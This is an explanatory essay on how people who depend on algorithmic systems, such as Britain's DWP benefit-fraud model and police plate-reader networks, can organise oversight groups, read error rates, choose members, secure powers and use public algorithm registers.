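# Public and community oversight of AI systems that people depend on

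## Depending on an AI system, trusting it and overseeing it

Public and community oversight of AI means that the people who depend on an AI system, most of them without technical training, organise to check it. These systems screen benefit claims, set delivery riders' pay, rank news and answer health questions, and the people affected usually had no say in their adoption. HKS Student Policy Review's *The Silent Algorithm* reports that the United States government's inventory for 2025 lists more than 3,600 uses of AI across 57 federal agencies, over twice the previous year's total.

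In Britain, for example, people who claim Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, have to wait for their first payment and can ask for an advance to cover bills in the meantime. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each request is to be fraudulent. If the estimate is high, an employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes this process. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. The campaign group Big Brother Watch estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the model scores around one million people a year.

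The provider of an AI system is the company or body that builds it, and the operator is the agency, employer or company that uses it on people. DWP is both here, since it lists no outside supplier. Often the two are separate, as when a landlord buys face recognition from a vendor, and each can blame the other when something goes wrong. The claimant is neither, but suffers the consequences of a mistake. When the model flags a legitimate request and an employee later approves it, the claimant waits a median of one extra day, according to DWP. If the employee declines the request, the claimant goes without the advance, at least until they apply again.

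The claimant depends on this system in the strict sense that they rely on it and cannot leave it without serious loss. They can choose not to ask for an advance, but no other office pays one.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that serves people badly. They can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). A restaurant owner notices when diners stop coming, even if none of them explains why. Staff at a benefits office get no such signal, because claimants cannot go elsewhere.

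People who depend on an AI system can therefore influence its operator only by complaining, which Hirschman calls voice, and that may not be enough. On one reading of Hirschman, people who cannot leave will complain more because they have no other option. On another, they will rarely complain because they know a monopoly loses nothing by ignoring them. If the second reading is right, a complaints form changes little unless somebody has the power to make the operator respond.

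A claimant who objects to the Advances model can appeal, but DWP handles the appeal like any other and has no separate process for the model. The employee who reviews a referral sees no risk score and does not know that the model sent the case. DWP sensibly arranged this so that the score would not sway its staff, but it also means that an appeal examines one decision and hardly examines the software. If the model sends too many people of a certain age for review, nobody can tell from a single file. Someone has to compare many files, and needs the right to see them. This is a job for an oversight group, meaning people who organise to check a system they depend on.

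In *Democratizing AI*, Michele Gilman describes how the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised building in Brooklyn, told tenants in 2019 that face recognition would replace their keys. The tenants worried about its accuracy for women and people of colour, and about the landlord using the data in evictions. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. Gilman also describes Joe Clark, who lost a food service job in the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance on his phone. The state's website required identity documents but did not fully work on phones, and the agency had no staff to help him. A trial with a few people like Clark would probably have exposed the fault, and none of them would have needed to understand the software. Gilman argues that people don't need to know how to build an algorithm to have an opinion on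 how it should affect their lives.

### Well-placed trust

Politicians often describe the problem as a shortage of trust. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown chairs the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that examines government spending. He said of the Advances model that departments must be open about machine learning because, without the public's trust, government is "doomed to fail in this area", as Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

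In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". She calls more trust a stupid aim, pointing to the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and placed their savings with him.

O'Neill reasons that because other people decide whether to trust an organisation, all it can do is be trustworthy and provide evidence of that. Trust benefits the person who gives it only if the recipient deserves it, so a poll showing that most people trust a system doesn't show whether they should. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, she says that the evidence should bear on honesty, reliability, competence and motivation, and usually on particular claims and commitments, since an institution's trustworthiness as a whole is hard to judge. She also considers misplaced distrust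 a mistake, as when parents who wrongly distrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles. An oversight group can similarly do harm by getting a sound system withdrawn.

Passive use and unqualified trust both fall short of this standard. Passive use is using a system without any means of checking or influencing it. The passive user may feel trust or suspicion but has no basis for either. Unqualified trust is relying on a system or its provider without asking for evidence or setting conditions, even when evidence is available on request. A claimant could do better than either by judging each of DWP's claims about the Advances model separately. DWP says that a person makes every decision, that a referral adds a delay of about a day, that the model is around three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud, and that it raises minimal concerns of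 discrimination. The claimant could reasonably believe the first claim and doubt the last.

O'Neill also requires that non-experts be able to understand the evidence, and many audits fail this test. Her example is the medical consent form, which protects the hospital from liability but is often hard for the patient to follow. She does not think more checking always helps, since targets and tick-boxes can distract people from the work itself. Any arrangement still requires some trust. In a lecture text on the University of Cambridge's site, she argues that all guarantees are incomplete and that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer. A group that hires a programmer to read code has to trust the programmer, but it can choose, question and replace that person. Stewardship goes further by giving control of the system or its data to someone who owes a duty to the people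 relying on the system.

### What can go wrong, and where to look

"The algorithm" is a loose name for several things, any of which can fail while the rest work properly.

Programmers write the code, which fetches the claimant's details, passes them to the model and acts on the result. A bug in it might misread a date or drop a field. But the code contains little about who counts as risky, which is one reason why people learn less from reading it than they expect. The model learns who counts as risky from its training data, which is made up of past cases. DWP used historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. If officials once looked harder at some groups than at others, they will have found more fraud there, and a model trained on their findings will send staff back to the same people. Training turns the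 data into weights, the numbers that determine the model's outputs. A simple model may have a few dozen weights, but a large language model has billions, and nobody can explain an answer just by reading them.

The Advances model produces a probability, and someone must choose the threshold above which it leads to action. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the model gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above the threshold for review. Moving the threshold changes how many people face a review without changing the model's code or weights. Operators also choose a finished model's settings and instructions. In a chatbot that answers health questions, these include instructions on what to discuss and when to send someone to a doctor.

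The staff procedure around the software can matter more than the software itself. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, compared child benefit records with travel records to find parents who had left the country. This was data matching and used no learned model, but HMRC stopped payments before establishing the facts. Of 23,794 parents whose payments it stopped, 17,048 turned out to be entitled to them, just over 1,100 did not qualify, and more than 5,500 cases were still open. *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki*, published by Polish Express, reports these figures from the Guardian. Under DWP's procedure for advances, by contrast, an employee looks at the case before anyone refuses the money.

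An oversight group can use three methods to look for faults in these parts. In a code audit, the group examines the system's source code, model file, training data and documentation. In an outside test, or black-box test, it gives the system inputs and records the outputs without seeing inside the system. In an operational audit, it uses records, outcomes, logs and appeals to examine what the system and its staff do in daily use.

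The choice of method matters because a system can pass one check and do badly on another. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, published its findings on the Advances model. DWP had shown it confidential material, partly on a site visit, and the IMA was assured that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). Yet DWP's fairness assessment from a year earlier, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), examined outcomes and found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. Staff then rejected referred requests at an equivalent rate in both groups.

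These findings are compatible because a model that never receives a person's nationality may still use other details of a claim that correlate with it. If one group has more referrals per thousand requests than another but the same rejection rate, staff also review and then approve more of its requests per thousand. A list of the model's inputs would not have revealed this difference. DWP judged the concerns minimal, but promised to retrain the model to reduce disparities by age and nationality.

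### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a person or case that a screening system wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the feature the system looks for. Readers need both ideas to judge claims about such a system, because one that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 30 of the applications contain a fault, a base rate of 3%. The screen catches 80% of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

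| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| No fault | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

Of the 121 flags, 97 are wrong, or about four in five, because sound applications outnumber faulty ones by more than thirty to one, and even a modest error rate among them produces more flags than the faults do. If 300 applications in 1,000 were faulty, the same screen would flag 240 rightly and 70 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in four would be mistaken. A stricter threshold helps somewhat. If it caught 50% of faulty applications and wrongly flagged 2% of sound ones, the original 1,000 applications would yield 15 right flags and about 19 wrong ones, but half the faults would be missed.

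A base rate of 3% is plausible for benefits. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* puts overpayments at 3.3% of benefit spending in 2024-25, though the share of people overpaid could be quite different.

The same arithmetic helps in interpreting DWP's claim that its model is "around 3 times more effective" than a random sample. One in five of the imaginary screen's flags is right, compared with 3 in 100 applications picked at random, so the screen is more than six times as accurate as random selection, yet four in five of its flags are wrong. If DWP means that staff find fraud in three times as large a share of the model's referrals, the share of referrals that are legitimate depends on the fraud rate in the random sample. If that rate was 3%, 91 in 100 referrals would be legitimate requests, and if it was 20%, 40 would be.

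DWP has no precise figure for the proportion of requests that are fraudulent. Sir Peter Schofield, then its most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that it runs no formal programme of random enquiries to measure this. It infers from wider statistics that fraud and error on advances came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25, or 0% to 7.5% of the money paid. Schofield said staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. Trendall calculates that this is about 2,300 rejections a year, under 0.2% of applications.

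To calculate the share of wrong flags, an outsider would also need the number of requests that the model flagged. DWP withheld the scale of the model's use from its public record, along with 16 other fields, under an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention of crime. It later sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the committee published in September 2026 as a *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A group seeking the missing figure would start there. The calculated share could still be too low, because DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses the payment, even if the employee has wrongly turned down an honest claimant.

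A comparable figure does exist for another DWP programme, Targeted Case Reviews, which re-examine existing Universal Credit claims. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, published by IBTimes UK, reports that the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of these reviews identify a payment error. Nearly four in five therefore find none, much as in the worked example. DWP is still only testing a model to pick the cases, so the figure doesn't measure AI's performance, but it does provide a baseline for judging the model.

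A flag can still be useful if the operator treats it only as a reason to look into a case. Under DWP's newest powers, banks must pick out accounts that may break benefit rules. DWP writes in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". In the example above, an operator that stopped payment on the flag alone would cut off 97 people with nothing wrong in their applications in order to reach the 24 whose applications did have something wrong.

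## Forming an oversight group and fixing its powers

### What people without training notice

People who live with the system can often judge better than its engineers whether 97 wrong flags in 1,000 applications are too many, and what a wrong flag does to someone whose rent is due. Several research teams have recently studied how well they make these judgments.

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people recruited online to judge 13 government decision systems, including tools for allocating public housing, detecting immigration fraud and monitoring students' performance. Participants first watched a short video on AI bias, answered two questions about it and followed a fictional social worker through a practice audit. Each then read plain descriptions of up to three systems and said what the system might overlook, how risky a mistake would be and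 which groups it might harm. The descriptions were simplified accounts of real government systems, and participants did not test working software.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants rated the risk of a mistake at 4.33 for immigration fraud detection and 3.20 for a system that optimises renewable energy production. Their ratings rose by only 0.14 points for each extra point of severity that the researchers had assigned. Most participants (81.5%) named at least one group that the researchers had listed as at risk, but on average they named only about half of the groups on the list. They seldom forgot race or national origin, but when the list included gender, age or parental status, they named gender half the time, age 43% of the time and parental status 29% of the time. Because the researchers wrote the list, participants got no credit for spotting a danger that the researchers had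 missed.

A group can overlook less than each member would alone. If nine people each independently had a 29% chance of thinking of parents, the chance that all nine would forget parents would be about 5%. But people with similar lives tend to forget the same things, so nine childless professionals would probably do worse.

The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes a British project in which 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents audited two real applications in a series of workshops. NHS Scotland uses the first, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, the School Attachment Monitor, is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists understand their bonds with their carers. Eva Fringi, one of the researchers,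 said the participants easily identified potential problems, including some that the developers didn't seem to have considered. Participants struggled to work out on their own how to measure these problems, but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples. They also wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and asked for a third option for aspects of a system that neither passed nor failed.

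*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) reports on an audit by 16 queer people at a research conference. Groups of four spent 30 minutes on hypothetical systems, such as a therapy chatbot for queer youth and a filter that removes sexually explicit images from social media. Participants asked who had defined "sexually explicit", since a filter that associates queerness with sex would take down drag performers' posts whatever the context. They also saw that even a flawed chatbot might do more good than harm for a young person who can't safely reach a sympathetic therapist. The study is weak evidence about lay people, because the participants worked in AI or AI policy. No one ran a technical audit of the same systems, so the researchers don't claim to have found harms that such an audit would miss.

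*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which reports on workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i, gives a better example of what local knowledge adds. ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain Cook mentioned growing tensions and his death in 1779, but left out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A fact-checker looking only for false statements might well have approved the answer.

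Experience with a system can also narrow what people look for. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), which covers workshops on search results, concludes that users learn to expect certain kinds of error and overlook others.

### Choosing members

Since people overlook groups unlike their own, the way an oversight group picks its members affects what it finds.

Members of city boards are usually appointed. In Oakland, California, the nine-member Privacy Advisory Commission reviews the city's surveillance technology. Seven seats represent council districts, one represents the council at large and one the mayor. This spreads members across the city, but two of the district seats were vacant in September 2025, according to the commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). Appointed members may also owe their seats to the politicians whose purchases they review.

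Elected members would have their own mandate. But elections favour people with time to campaign, and few claimants would turn out to vote for a panel that checks one benefits model.

Drawing members by lot, as courts do for juries, is the best way to get a cross-section of the people affected. Open meetings are a poor substitute because the people who attend tend to have strong views on the subject. In 2026 the Sonoma County Commission on Human Rights, also in California, held a public forum on cameras that read licence plates, and afterwards declared county residents "resolutely opposed" to them (*County Commission on Human Rights Offers Its Flock Camera Assessment*, Sonoma Valley Sun, 2026). A forum cannot establish what the county thinks. A panel drawn by lot could come closer if enough of those selected agreed to serve, but its members would start with no knowledge of the subject and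 take what they had learned with them when they left.

Associations such as tenants' unions, advice centres and disability groups can send representatives who have already seen hundreds of cases. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, can draw on this kind of experience. But associations have their own priorities, and many claimants don't belong to one.

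For a benefits model, it would make sense to draw half the members by lot from recent claimants and take the rest from advice organisations. A study by Jackson and colleagues offers too little evidence to justify leaving claimants out. They found no significant link between participants' age, gender, income or minority status and their ratings of risk, and suggest that organisers should worry less about demographic balance and more about good discussion. But only five of the 130 people whose backgrounds they recorded were immigrants or refugees, and participants had no personal stake in the systems they judged.

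### Pay, technical help and the agenda

The Citizens' Police Oversight Board in Akron, Ohio, where nine residents review the police's use of force, pays each member $300 a meeting. Members meet once a month for about two hours and do committee work in between, according to News 5 Cleveland's *How you can help oversee use-of-force cases involving Akron Police*. If all nine attended every meeting, the city would pay them $32,400 a year.

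Oakland's commissioners are volunteers, and The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) describes how this wore them down. They had spent months asking the police for records on license plate readers. When the city's chief privacy officer suggested that a few of them form a committee to work through the problem with the police, none wanted to join. "None of us have the bandwidth to investigate," said commissioner Reem Suleiman. A group that pays its members should first check whether the payment would reduce the benefits of any who claim them.

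Paying members does not give an oversight board expertise. The Oakland commission had no lawyer or investigator at the time. The one city employee assigned to it had other duties in the City Administrator's Office, which put him in an awkward position whenever the commission and a department disagreed. Brian Hofer, who then chaired the commission and had advised other cities, came to believe that such boards cannot work without an inspector general. He wanted full-time staff on the civilians' side to examine raw data and deal with city officials, rather than have civilians handle the data themselves. Akron has a similar official, Independent Police Auditor Anthony Finnell, whose office reviews every use-of-force case before the board makes recommendations.

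Technical helpers should answer to the group, which should choose them, receive their findings before the operator does, and be free to publish those findings. The operator may well have to pay, but it should commit the money for several years so that it cannot cut the budget after an unwelcome report. Much of the helpers' work will be turning members' concerns into measures, a task the Glasgow participants found daunting. If a member says that the screen wastes honest people's time, a statistician can suggest measuring the median number of days that a wrongly flagged applicant waits.

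Whoever decides what an oversight group reviews can make its work pointless. San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board reviews surveillance technology, but the city council decides what counts as surveillance technology. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reports that the council exempted police databases and fixed security cameras from review in January 2024. When the mayor proposed earlier changes, board member Seth Hall complained that the board had too little time to study them, according to CBS 8's *San Diego City Council votes in favor of amending surveillance ordinance*.

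A group therefore needs the right to examine any system that affects its people, and to receive the papers some weeks before it has to respond. It also needs to start early, as the Glasgow participants asked. The group can usefully ask whether a city needs a system at all before the city signs a contract, but a few months later it is usually too late. Even a group without formal powers can try to influence which questions get discussed. Sonoma's commission asked every city council in the county to hold a public session in the first half of 2027 on who benefits from plate readers and what the alternatives are.

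### A scale of powers

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks the ways officials involve the public on a ladder of eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials only try to educate people or calm them down. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens may hear and speak but cannot make anyone act. Placation, for example, gives a few citizens seats on a board whose advice officials can reject. Citizens bargain over decisions or make them only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

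The powers of an oversight group fit this ladder fairly well.

| Power | What the group can do | What the operator can still do | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be informed | Receive notices and reports | Choose what to disclose | Informing |
| Advise | Recommend a change | Ignore the advice | Consultation or placation |
| Demand a written reply | Get an answer, with reasons, by a deadline | Refuse on the record | Placation |
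| Inspect | See records, software and staff procedures | Dispute the findings and carry on | None |
| Delay | Hold up a launch or renewal until it has finished its review | Wait, then go ahead | Partnership |
| Veto | Prevent a launch or end a system's use | Go to court or seek a change in the law | Delegated power |

Oversight groups with weak powers sometimes achieve a good deal. At the Oakland commission's second meeting, in 2016, a deputy police chief explained publicly for the first time how officers used cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast to locate phones. The police had owned them since 2006. The commission drafted a policy that required warrants and yearly reports, and the city council adopted it.

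A response deadline can make advice harder to ignore. In Akron, the city and its police have 45 days to respond to the board's recommendations. Finnell had found old reports in which his predecessor made nearly the same recommendations as he did, and earlier police chiefs had let them drop. Now he follows up on each one and pushes for an explanation if the city rejects it. Kemp Boyd, who chairs the board, says the city has agreed with about 97% of its findings in more than 300 complaints. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the figure would easily be high if most findings cleared the officers, and the city can agree with a finding without acting on it. Still, the rule takes very little to adopt, and a group overseeing a benefits model could copy it directly.

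Arnstein's ladder has no rung for inspection, because she was writing about who makes decisions and gave less attention to who has information. A group with a veto but no access to records has to vote without the information it needs. Suleiman made the same point about advising, a much weaker power: "In order for us to advise, the information has to be accurate."

The power to delay gives a group something to bargain with, since a vendor loses money while it waits. Delay works better against new systems than against ones already in use. San Diego's ordinance originally gave departments a year to get existing technology approved or stop using it. A year later they had identified hundreds of items, and none had reached the council. The council postponed the deadline to September 2026 rather than risk disrupting essential services, as KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval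 of city's surveillance technology* (2023) reports. A council is unlikely to carry out a threat to switch off everything at once, so a group would do better to ask for the power to hold up expansions and contract renewals, one system at a time.

A veto is harder to justify, because nine unelected people could mistakenly scrap a system that helps thousands. One compromise is to let elected representatives override the veto in public, by more than a bare majority. Politicians already accept this arrangement among themselves. In San Diego, the mayor can veto a council resolution, and the council needs six votes instead of the usual five to override him (KPBS, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*, 2026).

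Arnstein's ladder also omits the courts. Oakland's ordinance lets anyone sue the city for breaking it. Hofer sued in 2021, as a private citizen, to get the plate-reader records that his commission could not get. San Diego's police persuaded the council to cap the legal fees in such cases, according to Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech Away From Police*. A cap makes it harder for residents to find a lawyer.

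### Deciding in advance what a finding will lead to

Whatever its powers, a group should agree with the operator on which findings will lead to which actions before it sees any results. Otherwise both sides will judge the results by what they already want, since the operator can call any disparity minimal and a group that dislikes the system can call it a scandal.

Oakland's police admitted keeping license plate scans for two years when their own policy said six months, and they had completed no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. In February 2021 the city's privacy commission recommended suspending the plate readers for two years, but a council committee told the police to produce the missing documents instead. The commission had to judge whether the technology's benefits outweighed its potential harms, and reasonable people could disagree about that. A rule that the readers be turned off if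 the police had not published an audit by 31 March would have left little room for disagreement.

San Diego had a similar argument in 2026. Police had used plate readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim he was allegedly in a relationship with. The police insist that this was not misuse, but several council members thought it was. One asked the police chief why nobody had told the council that officers could track people who were not suspected of a crime, and he said he did not know. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) describes the exchange. A written rule could have settled beforehand whether such a search was allowed and what would happen if an officer ran one.

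Rules about numbers need more care, because samples vary by chance. Suppose a group checks 50 random flags every three months from the screen in the earlier example, where about four flags in five are wrong. It should expect to find about 40 wrong flags. If the operator had to pause the screen whenever the group found 43 or more, about one check in five would lead to a pause even if the screen had got no worse. With a limit of 46, that would happen in about one check in 50. The group could use both limits, taking a larger sample at 43 and requiring a pause at 46. The lower limit would provide the third option that the Glasgow participants wanted.

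Such rules also bind the group, which cannot change the limit after seeing the figures. This gives the operator a reason to agree to them and protects a sound system from people who have already decided against it.

### How the boards have fared

The boards in Oakland, San Diego and Palm Springs all oversee automated licence plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing cars so police can search for a vehicle later. Drivers have no practical way to opt out. Many of the cameras come from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company with 80,000 of them in 6,000 communities, according to *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up* (Abramsky, 2026).

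Oakland's commission has the longest record. It grew out of protests in 2013 against a plan to link the city's licence plate readers, gunfire detectors and more than 700 cameras in one centre. The council limited the centre to the port and airport, and in January 2016 it made the commission permanent. Besides its work on the policy on cell-site simulators, the commission uncovered an agreement with ICE, the federal immigration agency, and the council then ended that agreement. In 2019 the city banned face recognition.

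The commission has had less success when the council and the police both wanted something. In October 2025 it voted 4–2 against a police plan to expand the Flock network, and Hofer and another member then resigned over what they saw as a growing emphasis on mass surveillance, Local News Matters reported. A council committee failed to pass the plan in November, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025), and Hofer sued the city again that week. The full council still approved the plan 7–1 in December, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). By June 2026 the commission was working on the rules for the plate readers. Minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission's Agenda* (2026) record that it backed a revised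 policy 5–0 and asked the police to report on whether sharing plate data with two more city departments had been effective.

San Diego's board also began with a scandal. The city installed "smart streetlights" in 2016 to save energy, and residents learned only later that the police were using cameras inside them. A coalition of more than 30 organisations campaigned for an ordinance, which the council passed in 2022. Departments must list their surveillance equipment, report on its effects and hold community meetings. The board, whose volunteer members the council appoints, then makes recommendations to the council, which makes the decision and reviews its approvals every year.

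In November 2026 the council used that yearly review to vote unanimously to withdraw permission for the Flock readers, five months after a majority had voted to keep them. The cameras will stay up until the city and the company agree on their removal. The board deserves little of the credit. In KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, two local reporters attribute the change to national attention, lawsuits over alleged misidentification and a news story about the internal investigation. The yearly vote mattered because it gave the council a set occasion to respond to these pressures. A group negotiating its powers might get more from a rule that makes permission expire each year than from an extra seat in the discussions.

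The Palm Springs police created their own oversight board for Flock cameras in August 2026. Its five members, whom the police have not named, include technology experts and critics of police surveillance. According to *Palm Springs Police create citizen oversight board for Flock cameras* (Avila, 2026), the board is supposed to operate independently and reports to the police. Anonymity may protect members from harassment, but it also prevents residents from bringing them complaints or checking whether any of them has ties to the police or to Flock. The critics on the board may ask hard questions, but the police could keep any advice they dislike from the public.

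| | Who set it up | Members | Who receives its advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | City council | 9 volunteers | Council, in public | No investigator; council can overrule it |
| San Diego | City council | Volunteers appointed by the council | Council, in public | Council can narrow what it reviews |
| Palm Springs | Police | 5, unnamed | Police | Depends on the body it watches |
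| Akron (no AI) | Voters, through the city charter | 9, paid | City and police, who have 45 days to respond | City can still refuse |

Akron's voters wrote their oversight board into the city charter, so the city council probably could not reduce the board's powers by an ordinary vote the way San Diego's council did.

### Token participation and unpaid work

Critics of public participation argue that it lends legitimacy to decisions already made, and companies give them some reason to think so. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents on responsible AI with what developers do, using a survey of 130 practitioners and interviews with ten of them. The guidance recommends involving outsiders to share power, anticipate risks and allow public scrutiny, but the practitioners mostly involved people for commercial reasons,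 such as pleasing customers or complying with rules. Even enthusiasts can make participation sound like marketing. Patrizia Di Campli San Vito, who worked on the Glasgow study, called it "a potential new selling point for AI", since a developer could say that a diverse range of people had vetted the product, though a buyer would not know from this whether those people had objected.

Refusing to take part also has disadvantages. Without a privacy commission, Oakland's council would almost certainly still have approved the Flock plan, but opponents would have had no official vote against it to cite. Hofer and his colleague chose exit over voice, in Hirschman's terms, when they resigned. They withdrew their names from a policy they rejected, but gave up two votes on the rules that now govern the cameras.

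A group should join only if it may publish its findings without permission, its members may publish dissents, and it may recommend against using the system. If the operator refuses these conditions, people will probably achieve more from outside, as the Brooklyn tenants did when they fought their landlord's face recognition, and as San Diego's coalition did before it won the ordinance. A body like the one in Palm Springs would not meet these conditions unless the police let it publish.

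The other criticism is that oversight shifts work from the companies that profit from a system onto the people it harms. Zhao and colleagues note that teachers have to spend extra time checking AI output for errors, so a tool sold as a time-saver can add to their work. Checking can also be unpleasant. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) lists the burden of inventing harmful content to test a system as one of the limits of user audits. The people best placed to invent racist abuse, for example, are often those who have suffered it. Participants in the queer audit worried about the same effect on queer workers who label hateful posts for a living. *WeAudit* (2025), which describes a tool for user audits, also warns that users have less power than the professionals who build the systems and receive the users' reports.

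Paying members answers part of this objection, and so does dividing the work sensibly. Members can review material that staff have collected instead of producing abuse themselves, and can stop whenever they like. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* proposes giving some of the exploring and reporting to an AI agent while people keep making the decisions. That would save effort, but the group would then depend on another system it has to check. The objection is right about responsibility, however much members are paid. An operator with a duty to test its system for discrimination still has that duty after a group of claimants offers to look, and this should be written into the group's terms. All 17 of the Glasgow volunteers felt strongly that people affected by AI should have a part in its development, but they had chosen to take part. Claimants who have no time for meetings have the same right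 to a system that works.

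## Finding out which system is in use and obtaining evidence

A group often starts with only a pattern in people's complaints. For example, several claimants at an advice centre might report unexplained delays, and nobody there knows whether software is involved. It makes sense to try the quickest routes first, since searching a public register takes an afternoon and a lawsuit can take years.

### Public registers

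In September 2020 Helsinki and Amsterdam opened the first city registers, public lists that describe the algorithms officials use. Helsinki's register began with a few entries, mostly for chatbots and library services, so residents learned little from it about systems that make decisions about people.

The Dutch national register is far bigger. It held 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, up from 1,034 eleven months earlier, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). A typical entry, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, covers software that Amsterdam tried out in 2023 to select welfare applications for investigation. The city names the purpose, the data (such as income, assets and housing situation) and the staff who check each result, and links to a privacy assessment. The city also says the model treats groups more equally than its staff did on almost all sensitive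 characteristics. But the entry contains no supporting figures, threshold or error rates, though Amsterdam disclosed test results elsewhere.

Dutch public bodies register their algorithms voluntarily, and some have left out the systems that residents would most want to know about. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), an investigation of the country's ten largest cities for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that Breda had no entries, although journalists had found the city trawling through data for fraud in poor neighbourhoods and sending officials on intrusive home visits without a legal basis. Rotterdam had 18 entries, while its own audit office had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms. By June 2026 Breda had two entries and Rotterdam 28.

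The Dutch data protection authority wants a legal duty to register algorithms. It found a fundamental rights assessment for only 5% of those in the register, according to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* reports that Andries Kok, a director at the association of Dutch municipalities, opposes such a duty. Britain and the United States have tried one, but their registers still have large gaps.

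Britain has required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that the repository held 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* gives a later total of 125. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who is responsible for getting departments to comply, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records". The government met its target of publishing records for all the tools it had identified in departments by the end of 2025, but that target left out the public bodies attached to those departments. The government only encourages the rest of the public sector to publish, so a group worried about a local council's tools may find no records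 of them.

New York City agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year. For 2025, 58 agencies took part, and 19 of them reported 86 tools, 56% more than the year before, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Agencies report a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps officials make decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits or safety. The housing authority and the probation department reported none, perhaps because they have no such tools or because they decided that theirs don't meet the definition. An audit by State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli found in August 2026 that the inventory was still incomplete and that the city had no formal process for handling public concerns about AI. The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to take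 complaints, but had announced little about it beyond six budgeted posts, as City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports. New York State has done worse, with only 13 of its roughly 100 agencies reporting anything for its first inventory and several well-known AI programmes missing, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026).

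The city's report shows that residents can influence what a register covers. After four public sessions at libraries in Queens, with 10 to 30 people at each, officials began asking agencies how autonomous each tool is and how often staff use it. An oversight group could ask for error rates in the same way.

The United States federal inventory is the largest, but published counts of it differ. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, a rise of 105% from 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 41 agencies and a rise of 69%, which is smaller because it starts from a higher 2024 total. Neither rise measures how much more AI the government is using. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began reporting research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI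 use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

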